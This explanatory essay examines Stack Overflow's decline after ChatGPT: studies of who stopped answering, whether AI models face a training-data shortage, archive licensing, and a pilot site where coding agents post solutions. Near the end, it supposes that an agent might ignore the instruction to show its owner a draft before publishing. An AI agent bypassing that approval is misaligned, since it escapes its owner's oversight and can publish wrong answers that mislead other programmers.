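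Most of the increase in consumers' average number of answers came from a change in who was still answering, not from people who used to ask questions starting to answer them instead. The 2,802 consumers who answered in both years averaged 2.77 answers before the release and 2.75 after it. Another 4,506, who had averaged 1.83, stopped answering, and 611 started. If these averages cover each full year, the consumers' total fell from about 16,000 answers to 9,100. They did not make up for the answers that producers stopped writing.

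Some long-standing contributors seem to have started using AI too. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) tracked wording typical of AI models in answers across the network. It separately analyzed 9,573 people who posted at least three answers in the year before ChatGPT's release and at least three in the year after. Their use of this wording rose more on sites with more code, though the difference was about 60% as large as the estimate for all authors. Only one of the measures was statistically significant, and people can pick up new phrases from AI text they read. But if AI did help write some of these answers, future models trained on them will be trained partly on the output of older models.

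### Did the experts leave or stay?

Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months, according to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026). Less established users tended to leave first, but after 2022 high-reputation users left at an increasing rate and steadily closed the gap.

Ching's explanation is "signal compression". If anyone can use AI to write an answer that looks expert, real experts get less recognition for theirs and may stop answering. This is plausible, but a record of who left can't show why. The share of producers' answers that askers accepted also rose, which suggests that many askers could still tell a good answer from one that only looked good.

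Experts had other reasons to leave, including a shortage of questions to answer and a dispute with the company. The Community Data Science Collective's *AI Didn't Start the Fire* describes how moderators and contributors suspended moderation and signed petitions after the company introduced rules on AI-generated content without consulting them. Some moved to Codidact, a community-run site.

Burtch and colleagues seem to contradict Ching. They found that the decline on Stack Overflow was concentrated among newer users. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarizes their finding by saying that experienced contributors remained active.

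Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Burtch and colleagues looked at the average age of accounts still posting questions. Suppose a site starts with 100 experienced users and 100 newcomers, then loses 20 of the experienced users and 50 of the newcomers. The experienced users' share rises from 50% to 62%, even though a fifth of them have left. Ching measured how quickly each group was leaving, and the rate for experienced users can rise a long way before it reaches the rate for newcomers.

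The studies also cover different periods. Burtch and colleagues' data end in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, so they would miss most of the change if experts' departures sped up gradually. Kim and colleagues' data run to November 2023 and show producers writing fewer answers.

Du, Li and colleagues at Beijing Normal University followed seven other Stack Exchange sites over a longer period, from 2016 to 2025, according to SmarterArticles (2026), in *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question*. They measured the share of newcomers who were still active a year after arriving.

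| Sites | Before generative AI | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% | 48% |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% | 24% |
| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% | 26% |

The two code-heavy sites lost the largest proportion of newcomers. Du and colleagues interpret the losses as a gradient that rises with how easily AI can produce answers and users can check them. But Cooking and Travel lost about the same proportion of newcomers as the science sites, so the gradient isn't smooth, and something other than AI may have reduced retention everywhere.

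About 58% of the most active users of the code-heavy sites remained active before generative AI and 54% after, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But a site that keeps most of its regulars each year still shrinks if too few newcomers replace those who leave. On the Data Science site, the connected core of users answering one another fell from 70 people in 2019 to four in 2024. The median wait for a first answer rose by two to five hours across the three groups of sites.

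The evidence is consistent with newcomers leaving first and some experts following. None of these studies shows who was still answering on Stack Overflow in 2026, after new questions had fallen to about a thousand a month.

### Will AI models run short of new programming knowledge?

Han and colleagues point out that Meta's LLaMA and the models trained on The Pile, a public collection of text, explicitly used Stack Exchange data. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that AI draws people away from question-and-answer sites and so reduces the supply of the public data it trains on.

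The worry is that future models will lack public answers about new software. Suppose pandas releases a version next year with a bug that appears only with certain old Windows files. Programmers ask their AI assistants about it, and a few work out the cause, but nobody posts the solution. The next model then has no public discussion of the bug to learn from.

This process might partly correct itself. If models became noticeably worse at answering questions about new software, programmers would have more reason to ask one another in public again, but they would still need people to answer. Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that when people leave a forum, the remaining contributors get less help and company in return for contributing and lose some of their motivation. A forum could therefore become too small to recover by the time people needed it.

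So far, models have kept getting better at programming without a steady supply of new forum questions. From December 2024 to September 2026, the number of new Stack Overflow questions per month fell by about 95%. Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizons for public models rose from about an hour to as much as 27 hours.

This doesn't settle whether models will know enough about new software. As described above, METR doesn't report results for new software separately, and models did worse on questions newer than their training cutoffs. But models can get information about new software from several other sources.

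The most obvious source is documentation. *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work* describes Context Hub, a tool that gives coding agents current manuals for programming interfaces so that they don't rely on outdated examples from training. This would solve the problem of a renamed pandas option. It works less well for a bug, because a manual describes what the software should do, and its writers may not know about the bug.

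An agent can also read the library's source code and run it. Given the old Windows file, it could try several versions of pandas, find the one that fails and trace the cause, even if nobody had written about the bug. But every agent that encounters the bug has to repeat the work. This approach also doesn't help much when the fault appears only on expensive equipment or after months of use.

AI companies can also get training data from their users' conversations, which can contain the question, the code, the failed suggestions and sometimes the fix that worked. These conversations may be better training material than a forum page, which often leaves out the failed attempts. However, contracts and users' privacy settings limit which conversations companies can train on, and when a conversation stops after a suggestion, the suggestion may have worked or the user may have given up.

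If private conversations with AI tools replace public answers, the knowledge will still exist, but fewer people will have access to it. INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* reports del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' concern that a shift from public to private knowledge would strengthen the companies that entered AI early. A company with hundreds of millions of users would see many failures and fixes, while a university building an open model would see few. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem* adds that knowledge may also move into workplace chats and internal documents, but that this won't necessarily make future models less capable.

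The shortage argument is therefore a weak reason to expect AI coding to stop improving. It is stronger for facts that people learn only through experience and don't write down in public, and it applies especially to developers of open models. Programmers who still search the web would lose access to those facts even if the largest AI companies had plenty of data.

### Selling access to the archive

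Stack Overflow's main response has been to charge AI companies for its content. The company argued in *Knowledge as a service* (2024) that a business could sell access to trusted data and reinvest in the communities that create it. OpenAI became a partner that year.

Licensing could recover some of the value that AI companies get from public answers, but the fees go to Stack Overflow, so they don't directly change a programmer's reasons to post. In the pandas example, the first programmer would still save $63 by asking the assistant, however much OpenAI paid for the archive. The fees would affect that choice only if Stack Overflow used them to make posting quicker or more rewarding. Paying people directly for questions would attract many that nobody needed answered.

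Licensing may even discourage contributors. *Good Question!* cites research on Unsplash, a site for sharing free photos, which found that photographers uploaded less and left at higher rates after their work appeared in an AI training dataset. Stack Overflow's volunteers have also protested, and *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) examines their reaction to the company's AI projects.

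Stack Overflow defended its business in an October 2026 post titled *The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated*, which Slashdot quotes at length. The company says that the public Q&A site is only one part of its business and that it turned toward corporate customers several years ago. In September, it released a new version of Stack Internal, which collects a company's private knowledge for its staff and AI agents. It has also brought back Developer Story, a page where programmers can show employers their experience and contributions.

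These are good reasons to think the company may survive, but they aren't evidence that the public archive will keep growing. An answer in Stack Internal is available only to one company's staff and agents. ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* quotes Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, as saying that "Stack is far from dead", but reports that many developers now regard the site as an archive.

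The October statement gives no revenue figures, so it doesn't show how much the company earns from licensing or how much of that it spends on the public site. Stack Overflow's *Our next phase* announced in 2021 that the technology investor Prosus had agreed to buy the company for $1.8 billion. That price doesn't help estimate these amounts either, because it was agreed before ChatGPT, when the site still received more than a million new questions a year.

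### A public store for coding agents

Stack Overflow is also trying to get AI agents to share what they learn, and on June 10 it announced a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents (Stack Overflow, 2026). The company gives the example of an agent in San Francisco that spends 20 minutes solving a problem that another agent solved in London five minutes earlier. The London agent's solution is lost to everyone else when its session ends.

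An agent using the new site searches it before starting work. If it finds nothing and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post. The post can be a question, a reusable design called a "Blueprint", or a "TIL" ("today I learned"), which records what broke, what the agent tried and why the fix worked. Other agents and developers who try the solution report whether it worked and under what conditions. Reputation comes from checking solutions, not from posting them. Each agent is linked to its owner's Stack Overflow account.

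Having agents post their solutions could greatly reduce the external cost because sharing would take so little of their owners' time. Suppose an agent solves the pandas problem and its owner spends two minutes, or $2, approving the post. If reading the post costs a later programmer $17, compared with $30 for asking an assistant, a single reader saves $13, more than six times the cost of approving it. The forum post in the earlier example needed 11 readers to recover its cost.

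The owner might also approve a wrong answer. At the assistant's earlier success and error rates, 80% of attempts would produce a working answer and another 2% an error that the owner missed, so about one approved post in 40 would be wrong. The reports from other users should catch some of these errors, but agents that rely on the same model may make the same mistake.

It isn't clear how strictly the site enforces human approval. InfoQ (2026) reports that publication requires it, and Stack Overflow's announcement also says that people approve what gets published. But the announcement describes this step as an instruction to the agent to show its owner the draft first, which the agent might not follow.

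The company also has a commercial reason to collect these posts, since the new site could supply more data to license to AI companies. The company tells them that records of real failures and their fixes would be useful for training and testing models.

Many of Stack Overflow's existing users dislike the idea of a platform for AI agents. The announcement scored minus 48 on the site's discussion forum, according to goncalovelosa's *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*. The question-and-answer format may not suit agents, since PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato* reports that they use TIL posts and Blueprints more.

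*cq exchange* describes a rival system from Mozilla.ai that lets agents store what they learn in a private space or a public collection. A company that chooses the private space protects its code and still benefits from its own agents' work, but programmers elsewhere have to solve the same problems again.
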